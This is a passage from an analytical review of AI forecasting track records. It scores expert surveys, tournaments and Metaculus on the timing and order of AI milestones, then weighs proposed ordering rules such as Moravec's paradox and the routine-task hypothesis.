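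| Forecast | Milestones | Happened | Actual total cost | Average total cost after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 | 6.24 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 | 8.55 |

The average score for a shuffle is 8.55 divided by 32, or 0.267. Levermore's draw of 0.31 was unlucky, since only about 17 per cent of shuffles score that badly or worse. The real forecasts beat the average shuffle by 0.05, not the 0.10 that his comparison suggests.

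To estimate how often chance would produce an advantage of 0.05, we can shuffle the forecasts among the milestones. This changes only S, the sum of the forecasts assigned to the ten milestones that happened. The Brier score equals (12.8 − 2S)/32, so a higher S gives a lower, better score. The real forecasts give S = 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 3.0. The average of all 32 forecasts is 0.2125, so ten picked at random add up to 2.125 on average.

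The variance of the 32 forecasts is 0.0423, so the sum of ten drawn without replacement has a variance of 10 × 0.0423 × 22/31 = 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The real forecasts are therefore (3.0 − 2.125)/0.55, or about 1.6, standard deviations better than chance. In an exact count, about 3 per cent of the shuffles do better than the real forecasts and another 9 per cent tie with them.

This is weak evidence that respondents knew something about the order, and much of it comes from one milestone, poker. Poker was the only task they gave a 90 per cent chance, and it was also the first to be achieved. Without it, the advantage shrinks to 0.9 standard deviations, and nearly a third of shuffles do at least as well as the real forecasts.

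The respondents also did barely better than a forecaster who gave every milestone the same probability. They expected about 9 of the 32 to happen, or 28 per cent. Giving each milestone a 28 per cent chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.216, almost the same as their 0.2125. Using different probabilities improves the score where the differences are right and worsens it where they are wrong, and here the two effects nearly cancelled out.

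Treating the 32 milestones as independent events weakens the calculation. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. His table supports this. Of the seven milestones at 50 per cent, the four that had not happened were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry. Most of the six successes at 10 per cent involved language or code, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Underestimating language models could explain most of those six errors, so the list contains fewer than 32 independent tests.

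Judges can also disagree about which milestones have been reached, and Levermore gave a 90 per cent range of 7 to 15. In 2019, for example, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft, but it received structured data about the units, whereas the survey's milestone requires a system to play from video of the screen. A lenient judge might accept AlphaStar, which would raise the respondents' advantage over chance from 1.6 to about 2.1 standard deviations. If the judge instead accepted the high-school history essay, which Levermore rejected in February 2023, the advantage would fall to about 1.4.

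### Angry Birds

According to Alexander, Angry Birds was the only milestone in the 2016 survey that AI failed to reach by the respondents' 90 per cent date. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players within four years and a 90 per cent chance within six. Respondents expected only poker to fall sooner. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, respondents expected Angry Birds to fall first, with a median date of 2024. By the time Alexander wrote his review in 2023, AI had begun to write school essays but still had not beaten the best Angry Birds players.

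If no large laboratory had seriously tried, the respondents may have been right about what was feasible, even though the record cannot show it. The same problem could affect other comparisons, because laboratories put far more money into language models than into catapult games.

Angry Birds also shows how much Levermore's result depends on his choice of cut-off. He scored forecasts at 5.5 years and rounded down, so the game counted as a 50 per cent forecast, with a squared error of 0.25. At six years it would have counted as 90 per cent, with a squared error of 0.81, and the forecast for phone banking would have risen from 10 to 50 per cent. If the outcomes stayed the same, the Brier score would have been 0.24, and the advantage over chance would have fallen to one standard deviation. Moving the cut-off by half a year therefore removes more than a third of the evidence that respondents knew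 the order.

### The 2022 survey

In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked a new group of researchers about the same 32 milestones in the same words. By Alexander's count, nine had happened by the time he wrote, all earlier than the median 2022 respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening as early as they did.

AI had reached some of those milestones before the survey began. All three judges Alexander cites agreed that Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected it in 2027. AI had learned to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python programs in 2021, but the respondents expected both in 2025.

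Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would list a milestone that had already been achieved, and so took the question to mean something harder. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that had not been achieved when people answered. If including past achievements had caused the errors, respondents should have predicted these five more accurately. But they put them four to ten years away, about as far as the rest.

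Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed model of each task and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for its apparent difficulty. If they chose the same number whatever the year, the predicted date would move forward with the calendar. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift that would result if respondents always gave the same number. In 2016, six or seven years happened to be about right for several language tasks. By 2022 those tasks were months away, so the same habit produced poor forecasts.

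The medians support this account. In 2016, 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years. In 2022, half the milestones had a median of exactly five years, including translation, folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning the Putnam. Because so many medians are tied, they give little indication of the order in which the milestones would be reached.

This habit does not explain everything, because respondents changed a few forecasts a great deal between the surveys. They moved their forecasts 24 years earlier for the Putnam, 29 years earlier for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 14 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel. The new Putnam forecast was much more accurate, since the 2022 median was 2027 and an AI system solved the whole contest at the start of 2026. The 2022 median for laundry was also 2027, but no robot had met that milestone by late 2026.

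### Both surveys on the same measure

Alexander's correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 and Levermore's Brier scores measure different things, so they cannot show whether respondents understood the order better in 2016 than in 2022, but a count of pairs of milestones can. By 2023, on Alexander's fuller list, AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones. Each of those 11 came before all of the remaining 21, so the order of 11 × 21 = 231 pairs is already certain, even though the dates of the remaining 21 are unknown.

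In this calculation, which is also new, a survey scores one point for each pair in which respondents gave the achieved milestone the earlier median, and half a point for a tie. The 2016 survey scores 145.5 out of 231, or 63 per cent, and the 2022 survey scores 154.5, or 67 per cent. Random medians would score 50 per cent on average, typically varying by about ten percentage points in either direction.

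Respondents in 2022 ordered the milestones no worse than those in 2016, and perhaps slightly better. Both groups did somewhat better than a coin toss, but chance could explain the difference. The 2022 respondents were wrong mainly about the pace. They placed many tasks five or ten years away just before language models completed several of them together.

The 2022 percentage may even overstate how well respondents predicted the order, because they could have known about the milestones that AI had already reached. But even well-informed people would put some pairs in the wrong order, since their ranges of plausible dates for different tasks overlap.

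Alexander's two tables also differ on two milestones, transcribing speech and making a video from a new angle. He marks both as achieved in the table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022. Counting them as unachieved leaves the 2022 score at 67 per cent, so this inconsistency does not affect the comparison.

### Open mathematics problems in the later surveys

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 survey's questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, but the list had grown to 39 tasks. VentureBeat reports that respondents forecast earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 tasks on both lists. They gave 35 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

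The forecasts for the four exceptions imply an order. Respondents expected AI to work out the equations governing a virtual world in 12 years, install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17, prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27.

AI took less than three years to solve the open problem. AI systems produced proofs of two Millennium problems in autumn 2026, while robots still failed at most ordinary housework. The respondents had expected robots to work as electricians a decade before AI produced either proof.

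Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 answer implied. The first proof came 21 months after the December 2024 survey. Grace's team had meanwhile found that researchers expected general human-level AI five years sooner than they had in 2023.

The 2024 medians are also hard to reconcile. Respondents expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2042, but did not expect a machine to solve a major open mathematics problem until twelve years later. They probably judged the mathematics problem by its reputation and did not connect it with their answer about machines in general. Both forecasts could still be right, since a machine better than any human mathematician might take years to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

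The four-year slip is limited evidence, because the 2024 sample was different and analysts may have calculated the medians differently. Such details are far too small to explain the error itself. A lack of expertise in AI does not explain it either, since all the respondents had published at leading venues, although probably few were specialists in automated mathematics.

### The 2016 list in December 2026

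Levermore and Alexander both judged the milestones in 2023, and nobody appears to have judged the full list since. Later evidence allows an update on a few of them. The table below lists these and some others that judges settled earlier or still dispute.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not met by 2023; no later ruling |
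| Grouping unfamiliar objects | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Folding laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not met |
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 (Alexander); not yet met that February (Levermore) |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Transcribing speech as well as people | 2026 | 2027 | Met by 2023 (Levermore); Alexander's tables conflict |
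| Answering questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
| Playing a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Disputable; no direct test |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | 2027 | Met in early 2026, unless a judge insists on human time limits |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Disputable; strong evidence from 2026 |

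The last two rows matter most for the order. In 2016 respondents placed these milestones further away than any others on the list, at about 35 and 50 years. AI reached the Putnam milestone in under ten. AI systems have also produced proofs that top journals would presumably publish. But Levermore's label for the theorem milestone is "prove and generate top theorems", and people had posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so a strict judge could rule that AI has met only half of the milestone.

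The computer-game milestone is uncertain for another reason. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but those are small puzzles made for the test. The survey's milestone covers any computer game and allows less than ten minutes of practice.

AI may have reached other milestones since 2023 without anyone recording it. Translation, phone banking and reading aloud all depend on language and speech, where AI has improved quickly. A fluent demonstration is not enough to confirm any of them, because each requires a comparison with people under the survey's conditions. If AI has passed all three, the count of correctly ordered pairs will change, because respondents in 2016 expected phone banking and translation fairly early, with medians of six and seven years, and reading aloud after a median of ten.

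## How tournaments and other scored forecasts did across fields

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys. The organisers decide in advance how to settle each question, and entrants often have money or a reputation at stake. The results can also show whether forecasters misjudged the pace of progress in the same way in every field or differently in different fields, in which case they may also have got the order of breakthroughs wrong.

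### Four benchmarks in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The table shows their central forecasts for the first year.

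| Field | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Robustness to images altered to mislead | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for mathematics and general knowledge fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. Expecting faster progress everywhere would have improved three of the forecasts but worsened the one for robustness. The forecasts still put the four scores in nearly the right order, reversing only robustness and general knowledge, whose results were less than a point apart.

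The mathematics error was also largely due to timing. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3 per cent, on the day the forecasts were for. The best score until then was about 7 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high if it had been for one day earlier.

The contest's average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. These weaknesses don't fully explain the miss in mathematics. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without any such limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

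A year later the largest error was in a different field. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the mathematics result, 69.6 per cent, fell within Hypermind's new forecast range, while the general knowledge result fell far outside the range for that field. Steinhardt's own forecasts were slightly too high for mathematics and slightly too low for general knowledge. Anyone who had concluded in 2022 that forecasters underestimate progress in mathematics in particular would have adjusted the mathematics forecast in 2023, when the general knowledge forecast needed it more.

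Steinhardt had expected general knowledge scores to improve whenever somebody built a better general model, and GPT-4 did set that record without special training. The mathematics record also required a team to choose to train GPT-4 further on mathematics problems. Progress that depends on such choices is harder to date, because the forecaster has to predict what laboratories will work on as well as what they can do.

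### AI and climate technology in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered other technologies as well as AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

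| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred on all four questions, which suggests that they misjudged the pace of AI. The olympiad result surprised them most and the reading result least. This does not prove that they misjudged mathematics more than language, because the four questions set thresholds of different difficulty.

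In climate technology the same people were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So general skepticism about new technology cannot explain the errors on AI. Participants misjudged how fast AI would advance relative to carbon capture, which is a mistake about order. The evidence for this comes from only a few questions, which the institute singled out as surprises.

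Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. The choice of questions favored the formula somewhat, since many concerned quantities that change slowly.

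### A survey that got mathematics right

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to forecast several measures for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 respondents with the results.

| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
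| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

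Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was under way.

Respondents predicted progress on mathematics and research problems almost exactly, but overestimated it on software faults and underestimated it on cybersecurity and computer use. They expected the software score to finish 26 points above the cybersecurity score, but the cybersecurity score finished one point higher.

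Among the four benchmarks with percentage scores, that was the only pair the respondents put in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Their forecasts were in the same order as the starting scores, so they missed the one change in order that happened. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and copied the starting order would also have scored 0.8.

Some forecasters had low expectations for cybersecurity because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

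These respondents expected unusually fast progress in AI, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those with the shortest timelines forecast the year's results no better than the others, so a strong view about the overall pace did not help them forecast individual fields.

### Mathematics years early, workplace use months early

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which is unrelated to the theorem-proving paper of the same name. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and has compared his own forecasts and the panel's with events up to October 2026.

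In mathematics, Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI passed 32 per cent a year early and scored 94 per cent in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast by his estimate. Most of the panel had expected even slower progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, Todd forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

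Workplace use came much closer to expectations. Most panellists thought that people would use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7 per cent, more than 40 per cent above the forecast. That is a large proportional error, but converting it into time allows a comparison with mathematics. Todd expected the share to reach 12 per cent by 2027. If use had grown at a steady rate from the panel's 4 per cent to his 12 per cent, it would have reached 5.7 per cent between four and eight months after the end of 2025, depending on whether he meant the start or the end of 2027. This estimate is rough because it mixes two forecasts, but an error of months is much smaller than the three-year error in mathematics.

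Todd attributes many of his forecasts that were too slow to a single mistake about the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this. The mistake cannot fully explain his forecast for mathematics, where he gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium problems by December 2027. He had also misjudged how hard new mathematics would be for AI in particular.

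The panel also underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

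Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. This is an exception, since forecasters otherwise seem to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly people will use it. However, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

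### The Metaculus record

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website where members post forecasts and are scored for accuracy. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Members had misjudged which kinds of progress would be fastest. Their forecasts were too slow on benchmarks and too fast on computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so on average the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow.

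But some of those measures have little to do with AI. One question was about the combined power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. The benchmark result is therefore more useful, and it agrees with Steinhardt's first-year results for mathematics and general knowledge.

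*Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) tested the skill of the site's forecasts by comparing them with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next answer from earlier answers in the same category. If s of n earlier questions resolved as yes, the rule gives the next one a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of resolving as yes. After three yeses in eight questions, for example, the probability is (3 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 40 per cent.

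Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. Its advantage on AI was 70 per cent as large, though Alexander, who reports these figures, calls it about half as big. The rule did equally badly on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.248 and 0.247, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time. Metaculus's advantage was therefore probably smaller on AI because its forecasts were weaker, rather than because the rule did better.

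AI may be harder to forecast. Alexander also suggests that Metaculus may choose harder questions about AI, or that its members may know more about other subjects. Open Philanthropy adds that its questions may have received less careful attention, despite the prize money. Metaculus rejects the claim that its AI forecasts are close to chance. It reports a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions and better performance on numerical ones. These scores are averages across all AI questions, so they don't show whether members knew which abilities would come first.

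### AI 2027 as an order forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts that AI will automate programming first, then AI research and then other work, with each stage speeding up the next.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define the first stage, Automated Coder, as the point when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the second stage, Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. At the third, AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

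Much of this order follows from the definitions. AI that can do all white-collar work can also write software and do AI research, so the third stage cannot come before the other two. It would be riskier to predict that AI will automate programming before some other particular job, such as accounting, but the three stages do not test that prediction.

In August 2026 the authors judged that events overall were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, though individual measures varied. Revenue, for example, was well ahead. Todd points out that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

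Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecast dates in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They infer that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, which puts this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

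All the authors now think that the second stage will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the third will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median date for the first stage alone was January 2030. In three months he moved his expected dates more than two years earlier but kept the stages in the same order.

The new dates are very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were between 1.3 and 3 times, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations put the second stage between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The second and third stages had not happened by November 2026, so nobody can yet score the full sequence.

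### What the questions leave out

Organisers prefer questions that they can settle without argument, which favours mathematics and coding. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks two predictions. The first was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. The official marks settled it, because several systems scored 42 out of 42. The second was that AI would turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing game. No official marks exist for that, so the forecaster asked two AI models, which agreed that AI had not yet managed it.

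Housework is largely missing from these forecasts as well. Steinhardt's contest, the four AI results from the Persuasion Tournament and the benchmarks in the 2025 survey all involve tasks that a computer can do without a robot. So they do not test the researchers' most conspicuous mistake about order, expecting AI to fold laundry long before it could do contest mathematics.

Many questions also depend on a single benchmark or on one company's decisions. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, and the median respondent gave this a 40 per cent chance. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so nobody could score the answer. Inside knowledge causes a different problem, because some of the people best placed to say what will arrive next cannot honestly take part. A commenter on Steinhardt's second review, who had entered both Hypermind's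 contest and the Persuasion Tournament, declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's score months before the public.

Forecasting questions about the order of events are rare. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) collects 125 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. Nearly all give the probability that one event will happen by a given date. In one exception, forecasters gave an 82 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive before room-temperature superconductors.

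Separate forecasts of two events can leave their order almost completely open. The same collection gives an 84 per cent chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers by January 2031, and a 59 per cent chance that an AI-written book will reach the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list by then. The chance that the robots arrive by that date and the bestseller does not is at least the difference between the two, 25 per cent. Either could come first in the remaining cases, so the probability that the robots come first could be anything from 25 to 100 per cent.

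## Proposed rules for which capabilities come first

Because forecasts of dates are a poor guide to order, some people have looked for an ordering rule, a property of tasks that predicts which ones AI will master first. Roboticists, economists and people who train language models have all proposed one, but each rule fits only part of the record.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Moravec's paradox now refers to the broader claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

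Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has had all that time to improve the parts of the brain that do it. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels harder than seeing because people are still much worse at it.

Erdil points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that age alone does not explain the pattern. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because being good at it brings little advantage while the rest of the species is bad at it.

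His argument begins with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The genome holds less than one gigabyte, which is at least 100,000 times too little. So evolution could have shaped the brain's layout, instincts and way of learning, but each person has to learn the connections themselves.

Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, for a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computing and far more data. If people still did better at some tasks, the brain must have had better learning algorithms for them. Erdil expects those algorithms to be best where natural selection was strongest and lasted longest.

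The theory also suggests that forecasters could measure how far the best performers are ahead of typical ones. Erdil thinks people call a skill easy when this gap is small. Strong selection leaves little variation between people, so a wide gap after equal training would be a sign that AI will automate the task early. A commenter on his essay objected that Olympic gymnasts are far ahead of everyone else. Another replied that walking and running are better examples of old skills, and that an ordinary person could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times as long as the record. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to a champion. But the walker would also lose every race, so the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in time or in wins.

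Erdil expected AI to automate several kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He did not think working in person would by itself protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but need little dexterity.

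His most successful prediction was about mathematics. He published the essay on 27 December 2024, the same month that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts estimated that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in about 2054. But he predicted an order without dates, which is easier to get right.

The rule fails most clearly on vision. Sight is ancient and vital, while writing is only a few thousand years old, yet AI could reliably recognise objects in 2012 and could not write fluent text until 2020. Erdil could reply that data also matters in his account, because enough examples can make up for a worse learning algorithm. But he does not say how much data offsets how much evolution, so the two factors together could explain either order. A defender could also reply that labelling photographs is a small part of what a one-year-old's vision does. METR found that AI is much worse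 at operating a computer by sight than at writing software, which gives this reply some support.

According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of a 2025 talk, the AI researcher Jason Wei said that tasks easier for people are generally easier for AI, which is nearly the opposite of Moravec's rule. Wei's rule works well within a single field. AI solved olympiad problems before famous open ones, and models fail more often on software tasks that take people longer. Moravec compared different fields, where human effort is a much poorer guide to what AI finds difficult.

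### How selection can create the paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes for AI as Normal Technology, objected in January 2026 that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers who call the paradox obviously true are thinking of tasks on which people and machines differ, such as playing football or searching the web. The same selection bias shapes lists of famous breakthroughs.

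Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

If the four cells hold a, b, c and d tasks, reading along the rows, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here the numerator is 625 − 625, so the correlation is zero. Half the tasks people find hard are easy for machines, and so are half the tasks people find easy.

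If we drop the two uninteresting cells, a and d, where people and machines do not differ, the numerator becomes 0 − 625 and the denominator is 625, so the correlation is −1. The tasks themselves have not changed, but in the 50 that remain, everything hard for people is easy for machines.

Partial selection can also mislead. If researchers remember only five of the 25 tasks in each dull cell, the correlation is (25 − 625)/900, or −0.67, and 50 of the 60 remembered tasks fit the paradox. Complete selection can even hide a positive correlation. With 40 tasks in each dull cell and 10 in each of the others, the true correlation is 0.6, but dropping the dull cells still gives −1.

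This removes most of the evidence for the paradox but does not disprove it. A fair test would be hard to run because no list of all tasks exists, and whoever wrote one could change the result by splitting one task into several.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Outside closed worlds like this, reasoning needs common sense, which supporters of the paradox also count as hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may depend on much older abilities rather than being a separate skill.

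He wrote that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against a broad reading of that claim. But mathematics is much less open-ended than most sciences, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so the proofs are little evidence of what AI can do in law or medicine.

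### Routine tasks first

Economists wanted a rule that would explain why computers had raised the demand for educated workers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules. They also proposed that computers make people more productive in non-routine work, such as solving problems and complex communication.

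Programmers then had to write out the instructions a computer followed, so a computer could not do tasks that people could not fully explain. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, traces this idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Drivers, for example, cannot list everything they do at the wheel, so a programmer could not write the instructions a computer would need to drive.

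The rule fits the early decades of computing. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that around 1980 the best predictor of a job's future was whether someone could specify the work as a simple procedure. Typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand all fit that description.

The rule failed once machines could learn from examples. Autor and colleagues had classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as non-routine, but machines later did both. In 2015 Autor added identifying a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and Susskind reports that an app for this came out the same year. By 2017 a neural network trained on 129,450 images could judge whether a patch of skin was cancerous as accurately as dermatologists.

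Driving is a weaker counterexample than Susskind suggests. He dates the failure to 2005, two years after the economists' paper, presumably because a driverless car crossed the desert that year. But that car did not have to drive in city traffic, and Autor and colleagues had claimed only that nobody could "at present" write the rules. Driverless taxis did not open to the public until 2020.

His example of waiters raises a different problem. In 2013 Autor and a co-author classed taking orders as hard to automate. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced that they would install 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. The restaurants had changed the task so that a simple machine was enough, even though it could not do a waiter's job. No measure of the original task's difficulty would have predicted this change.

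Autor defended his view by arguing that learning machines work out the rules people unconsciously follow, so driving and recognising birds had been more routine than anyone realised. Susskind replies that a machine need not follow human rules. Deep Blue's search, for example, was nothing like a human player's thinking. Autor himself compared Google's self-driving car to a train on invisible tracks, because it matched its sensor readings against detailed maps that people had prepared.

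Susskind proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone could write a routine that lets a machine do it, regardless of how people do it. This fixes the rule's logic but makes it less useful for forecasting. He does not list the features that make a task routinisable, so we can be sure that a task qualifies only once a machine already does it.

He also quotes an opposing rule from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The rule fit the image recognition of the time. It has worked less well since, because models now do mathematics that takes experts months and still fail at some instant judgements. Karpathy (2026) gives an example in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview about programming with AI. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50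 metres away, leading models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

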